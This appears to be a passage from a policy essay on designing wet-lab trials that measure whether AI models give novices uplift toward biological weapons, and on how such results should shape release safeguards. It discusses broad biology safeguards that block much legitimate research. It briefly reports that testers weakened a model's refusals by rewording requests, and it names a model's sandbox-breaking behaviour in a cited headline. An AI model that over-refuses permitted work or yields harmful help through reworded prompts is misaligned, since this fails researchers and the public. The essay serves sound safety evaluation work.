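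A developer must also decide whether to set the margin in percentage points or as a ratio. OpenAI's and Anthropic's language is closer to a ratio. OpenAI links its High level to an increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks, and Anthropic wants developers to show that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A ratio may also carry over better to the real world. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably fail far more often than a participant in a trial. If their true chance of success were one in a thousand, a 15-point gain in the laboratory couldn't usefully be read as a 15-point gain outside it, but a doubling in the laboratory might also be a doubling outside it. This assumption is plausible, but no trial has checked it. Ratios also work poorly when the control group's success rate is high. Of Active Site's controls, 55% succeeded at cell culture,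 so no model could have doubled that rate.

The margin also has to refer to a particular outcome, because small gains on separate tasks can add up to a large gain in completing all of them. In their planning figures, Hong and colleagues assumed that models would raise success from 53% to 58% in cell culture, from 58.5% to 85.5% in cloning, and from 42% to 63% in virus production. None of these increases is more than 1.5-fold, but the assumed rate of completing all three tasks more than doubled, from 18.8% to 40.4%. A developer that set a margin of "a doubling on any task" would have approved a model that doubled success on the whole sequence.

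The effect that researchers expect may differ from the effect that would matter. Active Site recruited enough people to detect a rise of 21.6 points because its pilot simulations predicted a rise of that size. That forecast about the models has no connection to how much uplift society could tolerate.

### Four of 77 against five of 76

In Active Site's trial, four of 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which works well for small numbers of successes, gives the range of true differences that would fit these counts. It starts with a 95% Wilson score interval for the true rate in each arm, which is 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI arm and 2.8% to 14.5% for the controls.

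The method then combines the distances from each observed rate to the relevant end of its interval. For the upper limit of the difference, those are the 7.4 points from 5.2% up to 12.6% and the 3.7 points from 6.6% down to 2.8% (the figures are rounded):

upper limit = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9 points

lower limit = −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points

A 15-point rise is far outside this range. If the developers had agreed beforehand to change their safeguards only for a rise of 15 points or more, they would not have needed to change them for the mid-2025 models after this trial, at least for novices and tasks like these.

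If they had chosen a doubling as the margin instead, the result from the same nine finishers would have been inconclusive, and a cautious developer would have kept its safeguards. Doubling a rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 percentage points, which is just below the upper limit of 6.9, and the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, so neither interval excludes a doubling.

A margin expressed as a difference and one expressed as a ratio can lead to different conclusions about the same increase. Two and a half times the control rate of 6.6% is 16.4%, a rise of about 10 points. The interval for the difference excludes a 10-point rise, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.5, because the true control rate may be lower than 6.6%. If it were 3%, two and a half times that would be 7.5%, a rise of 4.5 points, which the data allow. So a trial plan has to specify which measure the margin uses and how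 the analysts will calculate the interval, or people will be able to choose these after seeing the result.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether the AI arm did better than the controls. The P value was 0.759, which is high because the AI arm did slightly worse. This P value means the trial found no evidence of uplift, but it is not evidence that uplift is below some limit.

A decision-maker might prefer to know the probability that uplift exceeds the margin. The Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial can estimate this. It gives a 77.8% probability that AI models help at all with completing the core tasks, and it could also give the probability of at least a doubling. Its credible interval for those tasks extends to a ratio of 2.35, so this analysis doesn't rule out a doubling either.

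### How many people each margin requires

The margin also determines how large the trial must be. A common approximation for the number of people per arm is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the control rate and p₂ is the rate the trial should be able to detect. 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With controls at 6.6% and a margin of 15 percentage points, the calculation is 6.18 × (0.061 + 0.169) ÷ 0.0225, or about 64 people per arm. For a doubling of the control rate, it is 6.18 × (0.061 + 0.114) ÷ 0.0043, or about 250 people per arm.

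| Decision margin | Success rate it implies with AI | Does Active Site's 95% interval exclude it? | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | 11.6% | No | about 405 |
| Doubling | 13.2% | No | about 250 |
| +10 points | 16.6% | Yes | about 125 |
| Tripling | 19.7% | Yes | about 80 |
| +15 points | 21.6% | Yes | about 64 |

In the third column, the rows in percentage points use the interval for the difference, and the doubling and tripling rows use the interval for the ratio. Using Fisher's exact test, as Hong and colleagues did, would require somewhat more people than the table shows.

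Active Site's trial had 76 or 77 people per arm, enough for a 15-point margin but far too few to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The researchers' own calculation of statistical power, made after the trial, leads to the same conclusion. It uses odds ratios, which at this baseline are a little larger than the corresponding ratios of success rates. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which means a rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%. With an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17.4%, more than one in four such trials would still find no significant effect.

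Power describes what a design is likely to detect, but once the data exist, the interval is a better guide to what remains plausible. The trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a true rate of 17.4%, a gain of 10.9 points, yet the observed interval excludes a gain that large. The trial therefore still has value despite its low power. But low power makes "no significant difference" a poor summary, so readers should look at the limits of the interval.

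All of these figures are for detecting uplift, which is what Active Site designed its trial to do. A developer that wants to clear a model must instead show that uplift is smaller than the margin. If models made no difference, about 175 people per arm would give an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. If they had a small real effect of 2 points, the number would rise to about 410, because the true effect would be closer to the margin.

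Designers can reduce these numbers by choosing easier tasks. If a quarter of the controls succeed, a trial needs only about 44 people per arm to detect a doubling of the success rate. But easier tasks resemble the hard parts of a weapons project less closely. A reasonable compromise might be a short sequence of tasks with a moderate success rate, plus a few harder tasks for which the researchers record only partial progress.

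### What could make a trial understate or overstate the risk

The interval accounts only for chance in which people ended up in which arm, not for differences between the trial and the real world. In the METR essay, Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

Participants had little practice with the models. They received four hours of training and could otherwise use the models only during sessions, and the rules barred them from studying at home. Even perfect attendance came to only 156 hours. A determined person could spend much longer and would probably get better at asking the models for help. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the study may underestimate what more proficient novices could do, and recommend stronger and more frequent training.

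The participants also had only ordinary chat products, with no interface built for laboratory work and no connection to specialised software. Righetti points out that outside developers can take months to build such tools after a model's release. Hong and colleagues name one biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes fewer errors in sequence analysis, where the participants' models often failed. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly treats any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

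The effect of the trial's length is less obvious. Eight weeks was too short for most people to finish, and more time would surely have produced more successes in both arms. But part of the benefit in cell culture was speed, and slower controls would have had time to catch up in a longer trial. The result might therefore have been more people able to do the work but a smaller measured uplift.

Other features made success easier than it would be in reality. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, separated the tasks, and simplified the cloning task. It also supplied the DNA for virus production, so a participant who had failed at cloning could still succeed at the later task. Participants also didn't have to worry about getting caught.

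These conditions certainly raised absolute success rates. It is less clear whether they also inflated uplift, because they applied to both arms. A model might help more with finding equipment or planning a long project than with bench work, and leaving those stages out would then have hidden some of its value. The ban on asking other people for help also has an uncertain effect on uplift. With forums and email, controls would probably have done better, which would reduce uplift, but participants with models might also have used the models to ask better questions.

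A developer could try to allow for all this by choosing a stricter margin. OpenAI says it builds "appropriate safety margins" into its judgments, without giving a size. But a stricter margin can require a much larger trial. Suppose a developer considers a doubling unacceptable and thinks that practised users with better tools would see an effect half as large again as trial participants did. Its trial would then need to detect an increase of a third, from 6.6% to 8.8%, which would take about 1,800 people per arm. Giving participants more practice and better tools would cost much less than correcting for their absence with a stricter margin.

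### Whether to test novices or experts

Critics of the trial argue that novices are the wrong people to test. As models improve, they say, trained people should benefit before novices do, because they can make better use of the answers. If developers wait for uplift among novices before strengthening their safeguards, more capable users may already have had dangerous help for some time. The critics also note that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and that the person who probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001 was a senior researcher in American biodefence.

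Defenders of testing novices reply that there are many more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 people with a biology PhD. An expert would have to be about 1,500 times as dangerous as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk. This calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to do this. It also assumes that a model could give novices a realistic chance of success, since their greater number adds little risk if they still fail almost every time.

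The historical cases are limited evidence because there are very few of them and they come from a time when an untrained person had little chance of making a biological weapon. It isn't surprising that the people who got furthest had training. These cases show who could do harm without AI, while an uplift trial tests whether AI has enlarged that group.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and four co-authors at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection against misuse. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a protocol in order and on time in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years, but they think the simplest routes to misuse don't require that skill. They note that American universities awarded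 about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

Active Site's results support part of this. Most controls learned to pipette and grow cells without a teacher, but few managed virus production. Most of the people in the SecureBio authors' examples learned at universities or in competitions, where someone could correct their mistakes. The estimates also rest on the authors' experience as scientists, and people who became scientists probably pick up laboratory skills faster than average. Still, if a few months of practice can turn a novice into someone with useful skills, people can move from one group to the other, and a trial that tests only complete beginners will miss those who have.

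The definitions of the thresholds settle some of the dispute. CB-1 and High are about people with basic technical backgrounds, so a trial with experts couldn't replace one with novices. CB-2 and Critical mostly concern well-resourced teams and experts, so a trial with novices is almost no use for assessing those thresholds. An expert trial could still give early warning for the lower thresholds. Anthropic seems to reason this way already, since one of its reasons for treating Mythos 5 as CB-1 was that the model could save even domain experts substantial time.

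In Active Site's data, Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of prior biology experience on how much models helped participants with cell culture (P = 0.27). Nearly all the participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale, so this is very weak evidence about whether trained biologists would get more uplift.

A crossover trial is one design that suits experts. Each person does two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and half of them start with the model. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the problem caused by large differences between experts. However, the researchers need two tasks of equal difficulty, and whatever participants learn from the model in the first task may help them in the second. Experts would also succeed at many tasks unaided, so the main outcome would have to be time saved or errors avoided. A developer would then need a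 decision margin in those units, but nobody can yet translate a 40% saving in a postdoc's time into a change in the risk of an attack.

CB-2 is even harder to test. It concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so the natural comparison is between teams that have the model and teams that have the specialist. With only hundreds of such specialists available, researchers couldn't recruit enough of them for a conventional trial. Righetti adds that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that research that could be misused needs closer oversight. Developers will probably have to judge CB-2 from small studies and expert opinion for some time.

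For the lower thresholds, the most informative participants may be recent graduates in biology or a related field who have taken laboratory courses but never worked independently. Neither side of the argument has concentrated on this group, but they fit the wording of CB-1 and High better than complete beginners or experienced virologists do. There are enough of them to recruit, and they are more likely than beginners to finish a hard task, so a trial would need fewer participants.

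## Placing the trial in the release decision

After choosing its participants and decision margin, a developer still has to decide when to run the trial. It can make the trial a gate that every model must pass before launch. It can instead run a series of trials in parallel with releases to check whether the quick pre-launch tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. It can also launch with precautionary safeguards, run a trial on the released model, and then tighten or relax the safeguards. A gate gives the most protection but hardly fits the current pace of releases. Parallel and post-launch trials fit that pace, but they are acceptable only if the developer can still correct a model after releasing it.

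### Why a gate for every model doesn't work

An eight-week trial is too long for a launch window of days or weeks, and it barely fits between one model's release and the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An eight-week trial of Fable 5.1 that began on launch day would have ended in late October, leaving about two weeks to analyse the results before that announcement. If Anthropic had required the trial before release, Fable 5.1 would have been held back until its successor was nearly ready.

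A shorter trial would help only a little. Active Site's sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, but cells take days to grow no matter how long people spend in the lab. Participants also need time to fail, work out why and try again.

Developers can gain some time by testing an unfinished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic ran its slower tests with people on an earlier snapshot with the refusals removed, and automated scores made it confident that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. An eight-week laboratory trial could start early in the same way. But any conclusion about the finished model would then depend on the quick automated tests, which the trial is supposed to check. The developer would also have to give dozens of newly recruited novices an unreleased model without safeguards.

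SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 shows what kind of testing can fit in a launch window. OpenAI had turned off its filters for biological content, and SecureBio's scientists found that the model still mostly kept to high-level advice on risky questions. They thought this probably limited the help to novices but might leave something useful for experienced people. They could weaken some refusals by rewording a request, and some answers that began with a refusal went on to give part of what they had asked for. These findings are useful to a developer about to set its safeguards. But the judgment about novices came from three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, and no novice took part.

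Requiring a trial result before general release is more practical if a developer first gives the model only to vetted partners, because the trial can run while they use it. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use about two months after Mythos Preview, which it had given only a limited release. Active Site's laboratory phase took roughly as long. However, Fable 5 was somewhat more capable, so a trial of Mythos Preview would have tested a weaker model than the one released for general use.

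### Trials that run alongside releases or after them

Righetti thinks running a trial for every release is infeasible. In his essay for METR, he proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each testing several models together. Every new model would still go through the benchmarks, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks can be trusted.

Suppose a trial included one model that scored 45% on SecureBio's virology test and another that scored 55%. If participants using the higher-scoring model did clearly better in the lab, a developer would have some reason to treat a later score of 65% as a warning. If they did no better, the score would no longer be a good guide to novice uplift, and developers would need a different quick test.

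Active Site's trial couldn't make this comparison because participants in the AI arm could use any of several models. A trial that calibrates benchmarks needs a separate arm for each model. Righetti says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding a model is straightforward, which is true if all participants choose from the same set of models, but separate arms need many more people. Detecting a doubling from Active Site's baseline requires roughly 250 people per arm, so a trial with two models and a control arm would need about 750. Easier tasks would reduce that number, as would sharing one control arm among several developers.

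A trial in a parallel series that finished between launches could also inform Anthropic's next risk report without delaying any model. Anthropic publishes these reports in addition to the system card for each major release, and they cover all its models at once. It published one in February 2026 and another in August.

A post-launch trial has a narrower purpose, which is to test whether the safeguards on a particular released model are right. Unlike in earlier testing, participants can use the actual product, including tools outside developers have built for it, and the researchers don't have to keep the model secret. Even if the model is out of date by the time the results arrive, its safeguards may still be in use. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so a trial of Fable 5 could have led to changes in Fable 5.1.

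One trial can serve both purposes if it includes a recently released model. The main weakness of testing after launch is the developer's incentives. A developer that lacks evidence before launch has to wait, but after launch it has a reason to find fault with the trial, because tightening the safeguards takes something away from paying customers. Finding fault would be harder if the developer had published its decision margin, and what it would do if the result fell on either side, before the first participant started.

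### How much of a release can be undone

Righetti's proposal requires release decisions to be meaningfully reversible. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can add stronger safeguards if a trial shows they are needed. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable in the meantime if misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the developer can't roll the release back, if the stakes between trials are too high, or if the next trial is too far away.

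Developers can change hosted releases quickly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026, days after their launch, because of a US export-control directive. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Neither change was related to an uplift trial, but a developer could also withdraw access or adjust safeguards in response to a trial result.

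Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Someone who obtained a good protocol in the first month still has it after the developer tightens the safeguards. Other companies may have trained their own models on the outputs. Thieves could also copy the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities.

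An invented example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a model with inadequate safeguards raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the developer corrects the problem after four months, the model has added about 0.03 percentage points of risk. If the developer has published the weights, the extra risk continues for as long as the model is worth using, and over five years it adds up to about 0.5 points, 15 times as much. If the model instead raised the yearly chance to 1.1%, four months alone would add about 0.33 points, and waiting for a trial would be hard to defend.

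Published weights can't be recalled. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train it further to remove its refusals. The trial therefore has to be finished before publication. It also has to test the model that people could make from the weights, so participants should use a version without refusals and with good biology tools attached. A trial of the model as published could greatly understate the risk.

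An open-weight developer could offer the model as a hosted service during the months-long trial and publish the weights afterwards. It could also avoid spending $1.9 million on its own trial by relying on a trial of a more capable model. If novices gained little from a stronger model without safeguards, they would probably gain little from a weaker one. Anthropic (2026) used similar reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, judging that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The argument is less reliable for open weights because someone could train the weaker model specifically for biology and overtake the stronger one in that field.

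A developer might instead argue that its model adds little to the open models already available. Researchers could test this by giving the control arm the best existing open model. But if each new model is only slightly better than the last, every developer could pass such a test while the total uplift kept growing, so the trial also has to keep the comparison with people who have only the internet.

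### What each result should lead to

Without a decision margin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a rule that links a trial result to an action. The table below gives one possible rule. "Interval" means the 95% confidence interval for uplift, in the same units as the margin.

| Trial result | Safeguards | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear uplift (the whole interval is above the margin) | Require strong safeguards on every general-use version and test them against determined users | Give versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted users | Don't publish, and improve protection against theft |
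| Uplift excluded (the whole interval is below the margin) | Relax those aimed at the users and tasks in the trial, and keep the others | Widen in steps, with monitoring | Publish only if the trial used a version without safeguards and other evidence covers other threats |
| Inconclusive (the interval includes the margin) | Keep the precautionary safeguards and collect more data | Give versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted users | Hold back |
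| No current trial | Use the quick tests, and assume the worse case if the model outscores experts | Give versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted users | Hold back, unless a trial has cleared a more capable model |

"Uplift excluded" means that the trial ruled out an amount of help that would matter, though the model may still have given some help. Active Site's result belongs in the "uplift excluded" row if the margin is 15 percentage points and in the inconclusive row if the margin is a doubling. Either way, the result applies to the models of mid-2025. The models released in the autumn of 2026 belong in the last row.

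An inconclusive trial leads to almost the same actions as no trial. This is deliberate, because otherwise a developer could justify looser safeguards by running a trial too small to detect an effect. But a developer that is content with its precautionary safeguards then has little reason to pay for a trial. Legitimate biologists would gain most from a clear result, but they don't usually fund these trials.

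In every row, the developer needs working safeguards before the result arrives. Righetti notes that classifiers for chemical and biological threats probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that started work only after a trial found clear uplift would have to leave the model without safeguards or withdraw it in the meantime. He also expects early deployment to help developers block fewer harmless questions, because they can learn from stress tests and customers' complaints.

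The Fable 5 release supports his point. Anthropic says it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first so it could launch the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. The 85% cut in biology blocks came about two months later. Having the safeguards ready also makes it easier for a developer to accept bad trial results, because it can respond by changing a setting instead of delaying a product.

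### What has decided releases so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly followed the last row of the table. They used quick tests and small studies with people, and took precautions when the results no longer ruled out that a model had crossed a threshold.

| Release | Decision on biology | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Stronger safeguards, as a precaution | Anthropic could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic training |
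| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High, as a precaution | OpenAI had no definitive evidence of meaningful help but couldn't dismiss the risk |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Same level of safeguards as Opus 4 | Computer-based tests, a written-protocol trial and expert interviews with the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Safeguards for CB-1, CB-2 not crossed | A written-protocol trial, an expert panel and computer-based tests |
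| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Safeguards for CB-1, CB-2 not crossed, extra limits on Fable | A planning exercise, expert panels and computer-based tests |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Same as June | Comparison with earlier models, a planning exercise and expert panels |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High, as a precaution | Four question-and-answer tests |

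None of these decisions depended on a wet-lab trial. Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Opus 4 and has applied them to its most capable models since then. They include classifiers against weapons-related requests and protection against theft of the weights. In June the company explained that strong results from experts, and from earlier models it had been unable to clear, would lead it to treat Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For this threshold, a wet-lab trial could therefore only have removed a precaution that Anthropic had already taken. Active Site's trial gave weak grounds for removing it because the trial tested older models and didn't rule out a doubling.

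For CB-2, Anthropic presumes the opposite and treats a model as below the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement therefore push such judgments towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would make developers err on the side of caution. The criticism is fair for the formal judgment, but Anthropic still put extra protections on Fable 5 after deciding that it fell short of CB-2, which is close to what a warning level would have required. Anthropic did this voluntarily, however, and a written warning level would make the same response harder to skip under commercial pressure.

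### The written-protocol trials

Of the tests used in these decisions, Anthropic's trials on written virology protocols come closest to a laboratory trial. Biologists with PhDs wrote a complete procedure for making a virus from synthetic DNA, some with a model and some with only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and counted critical failures, up to 18, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

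Anthropic decided in advance to treat the Opus 4.5 result as an important signal if the model at least doubled the controls' mean score, or if people using it averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The mean score with Opus 4.5 was 0.668, or 1.97 times that of the controls, which fell just short of the first criterion. Participants using the model averaged 5.8 critical failures, which clearly missed the second.

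The ratio of 1.97 is too close to 2 to be strong evidence. Ten people used Opus 4.5 and 11 were in the control arm. The control mean must have been about 0.34, so the AI arm needed about 0.68 to reach a doubling. If one participant with the model had scored 0.1 higher, the ratio would have been about 2. Anthropic seems to have recognised how easily the result could have changed, because it wrote that ruling out the next threshold was "less clear" than it would like. One internal team wrote up the evidence, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy made the decision. Anthropic then released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

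In the trial for Mythos Preview, twelve people used the new model, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours to work, spread over three days for the two model groups. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two.

By then, Anthropic had changed its criterion from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8. A result of 4.3 failures would have been an important signal under the November standard but was not even notable under the April one. Anthropic's reason was that the task concerned a known, published protocol, and it now treated the trial as evidence about known weapons. In November it had used the trial to assess a higher threshold and had warned that it might revise the figures.

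The stricter limit is defensible, since a protocol with four critical failures doesn't work. The change had no obvious effect on the outcome, because Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway. Still, a limit that changes between models, just when the newer model would have passed the old one, gives outsiders little assurance. Anthropic could have reported the result against both the old and new limits.

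Anthropic also describes a significant gap, even for experts, between writing a perfect protocol for this task and carrying it out. It says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill. A wet-lab trial could measure that gap for safer tasks, but neither decision used such a result.

### Why Anthropic split Mythos 5 in two

Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had new classifiers that restricted advanced biology, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but was much less confident of this than before, and thought the model could already help well-resourced teams considerably.

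The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a planning exercise on a harmless problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had beaten all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

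However, Anthropic also found that the model had few original ideas, made over-optimistic plans and often continued with a plan after detecting a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and testing found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic also gave less weight to its most impressive results because AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. It says it knows this effect best from software engineering and believes it extends to biology. A laboratory trial could measure whether it does. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test before launch whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

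Some of that checking could happen after launch. Because the crop exercise has a beneficial aim, a laboratory could carry out the safe parts of several plans and see whether the non-specialists' plans worked as well as the specialists'. This would test whether the graders were right to prefer the non-specialists' plans, though it wouldn't be an uplift trial for novices.

### Small panels and missing outside review

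Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September. Critics agreed that the model probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but said that Anthropic's judgment depended too much on a few people's opinions. The evidence came mainly from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry.

According to Anthropic, two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist. The third rated it 0. With only three experts, replacing one could reverse the overall impression.

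The crop exercise's results were similarly unstable. In September, two teams had a specialist and three did not, and this time the specialist teams came out slightly ahead. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5, so specialists' knowledge should, if anything, have mattered less with it. The change in the ranking probably reflects who took part. Anthropic put more weight on the graders' inability to tell the two kinds of team apart reliably, which is sounder than relying on any ranking of five submissions.

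The critics also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions, although METR had examined its claims about automated AI research. They wanted an outside organisation to see the unpublished data and judge those conclusions. They also suspected that one of the computer-based design tests understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

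Anthropic's own account only partly answers the complaint about outside review. The Frontier Design Group worked with Anthropic on the crop exercise, and independent experts graded it. For the November release, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR among the organisations that tested the model beforehand. But the critics were asking for outsiders to review the conclusion a company draws from all its tests, which is different from running a test.

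A parallel series of laboratory trials would answer some of these objections, since an independent team would collect the data and score it without knowing who had used a model. The trials would tell us more about CB-1 than about CB-2, because trials with novices can't show whether a model replaces a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's policy allows the company to omit slow tests such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. That is sensible if a recent trial of a stronger model exists. Otherwise, a developer could release a long series of modest upgrades without ever running a laboratory trial.

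### What precaution costs biologists

Broad safeguards stop legitimate work as well as misuse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi wrote that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users of Fable 5 to an older model. Constantin reported that the safeguards still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology after the August changes. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, but it still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security.

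When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead. On SecureBio's virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so the fallback may be almost as good for practical virology questions. Users probably lose more on long research projects, where the newest models have a bigger advantage. People who built their own software on Fable 5 also lost more, because its API blocked such requests without sending them to another model unless developers had set up a fallback.

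Biologists can apply for wider access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. This helps most if they work for an established organisation with time to apply. For a small laboratory or a researcher in a country with few contacts at Anthropic, the delay in getting access could matter more than the difference between two models. Nobody has published figures on how much research the safeguards have slowed or prevented, so nobody can yet compare these effects on research with the reduction in risk.

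A favourable result from a novice trial would remove only part of this burden on biologists. Anthropic uses narrower classifiers to block help with known weapons, and a trial with novices is directly relevant to those. It set the broader limits on Fable because it was concerned that the model might help well-resourced teams develop new weapons. To justify relaxing them, Anthropic would need evidence about trained biologists, whom no published wet-lab uplift trial has tested. Until it has that evidence, faster vetting and more precise classifiers could reduce the burden on biologists without giving everyone access to the unrestricted model.

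## Why a trial's result ages

A wet-lab trial measures the gap in success between an AI arm and a control arm at one moment, and both arms change afterwards. Developers release better models, people learn to get more out of them, and companies build tools around them, all of which tends to raise success in the AI arm. AI has also become part of ordinary internet use, which changes the control arm and can shrink the measured gap even while novices in general become more able to do the work.

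| What changes | AI arm | Control arm | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improve | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Users get more from models | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Developers build tools and interfaces around models | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| AI enters ordinary search, and controls may use it | Little change | Rises | Falls |
| Controls are habitual AI users who have to work without it | May rise | May fall | May rise |

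If a later trial finds less uplift than an earlier one, models may be helping less, or people in the control arm may already be getting some of that help.

### Where the cloning attempts went wrong

The best evidence that better models would have changed Active Site's result comes from the trial's own records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, published in November. The team rebuilt participants' timelines from the trial's metadata and read their conversations with the models. People had disagreed about whether the trial found no significant uplift because novices lacked tacit knowledge or because the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

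The reanalysis began with a part of molecular cloning that involves no lab work. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17 and choose a method for joining them. Nobody could succeed later without getting this right, and a model with enough context should have been able to help. The participants' notebooks also showed what each had used.

In the AI arm, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to produce the correct DNA in the lab. On those figures, a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

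But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and the original analysis counted such requests as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues instead coded each person by the pieces they used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. By this measure, 27 people used a wrong combination, including the four the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Of the 33 who chose correctly, four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 left who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41% rather than 21%.

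About half of the people who requested materials ended up with a plan that couldn't work, regardless of their lab skills. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Coding by the last attempt can misclassify people. Someone who chose correctly at first, made a mistake at the bench, and then switched to a wrong combination would count as a planning failure, which would make the 41% too high. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the bench success rate, because nobody can know whether the people with wrong plans would also have failed at the bench.

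Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. The newer models also give good advice more reliably when the prompt is poor, which may matter as much as the corrected mistakes because beginners often don't know which details to include. The researchers conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

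This weakens the case that people failed the cloning task because they lacked tacit knowledge. That explanation still has some support, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

Developers also can't assume that every new model will correct the mistakes that mattered. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) describes a test of 18 leading models on 450 questions from laypeople about digital privacy and security. In most model families, scores barely changed between versions, and some newer versions did worse. The average was already about 82%, which left less room for improvement, and the work still awaits peer review. But about one answer in ten scored below 65%, and some of those could have put the user in danger. Similarly, for a novice in the lab, one wrong answer at an essential step can cancel out many right ones.

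### What correct advice might have changed

A simple projection gives a sense of how much the models' mistakes may have cost. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and followed it, and had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 with a workable plan:

60 × (12 ÷ 29) ≈ 25 people

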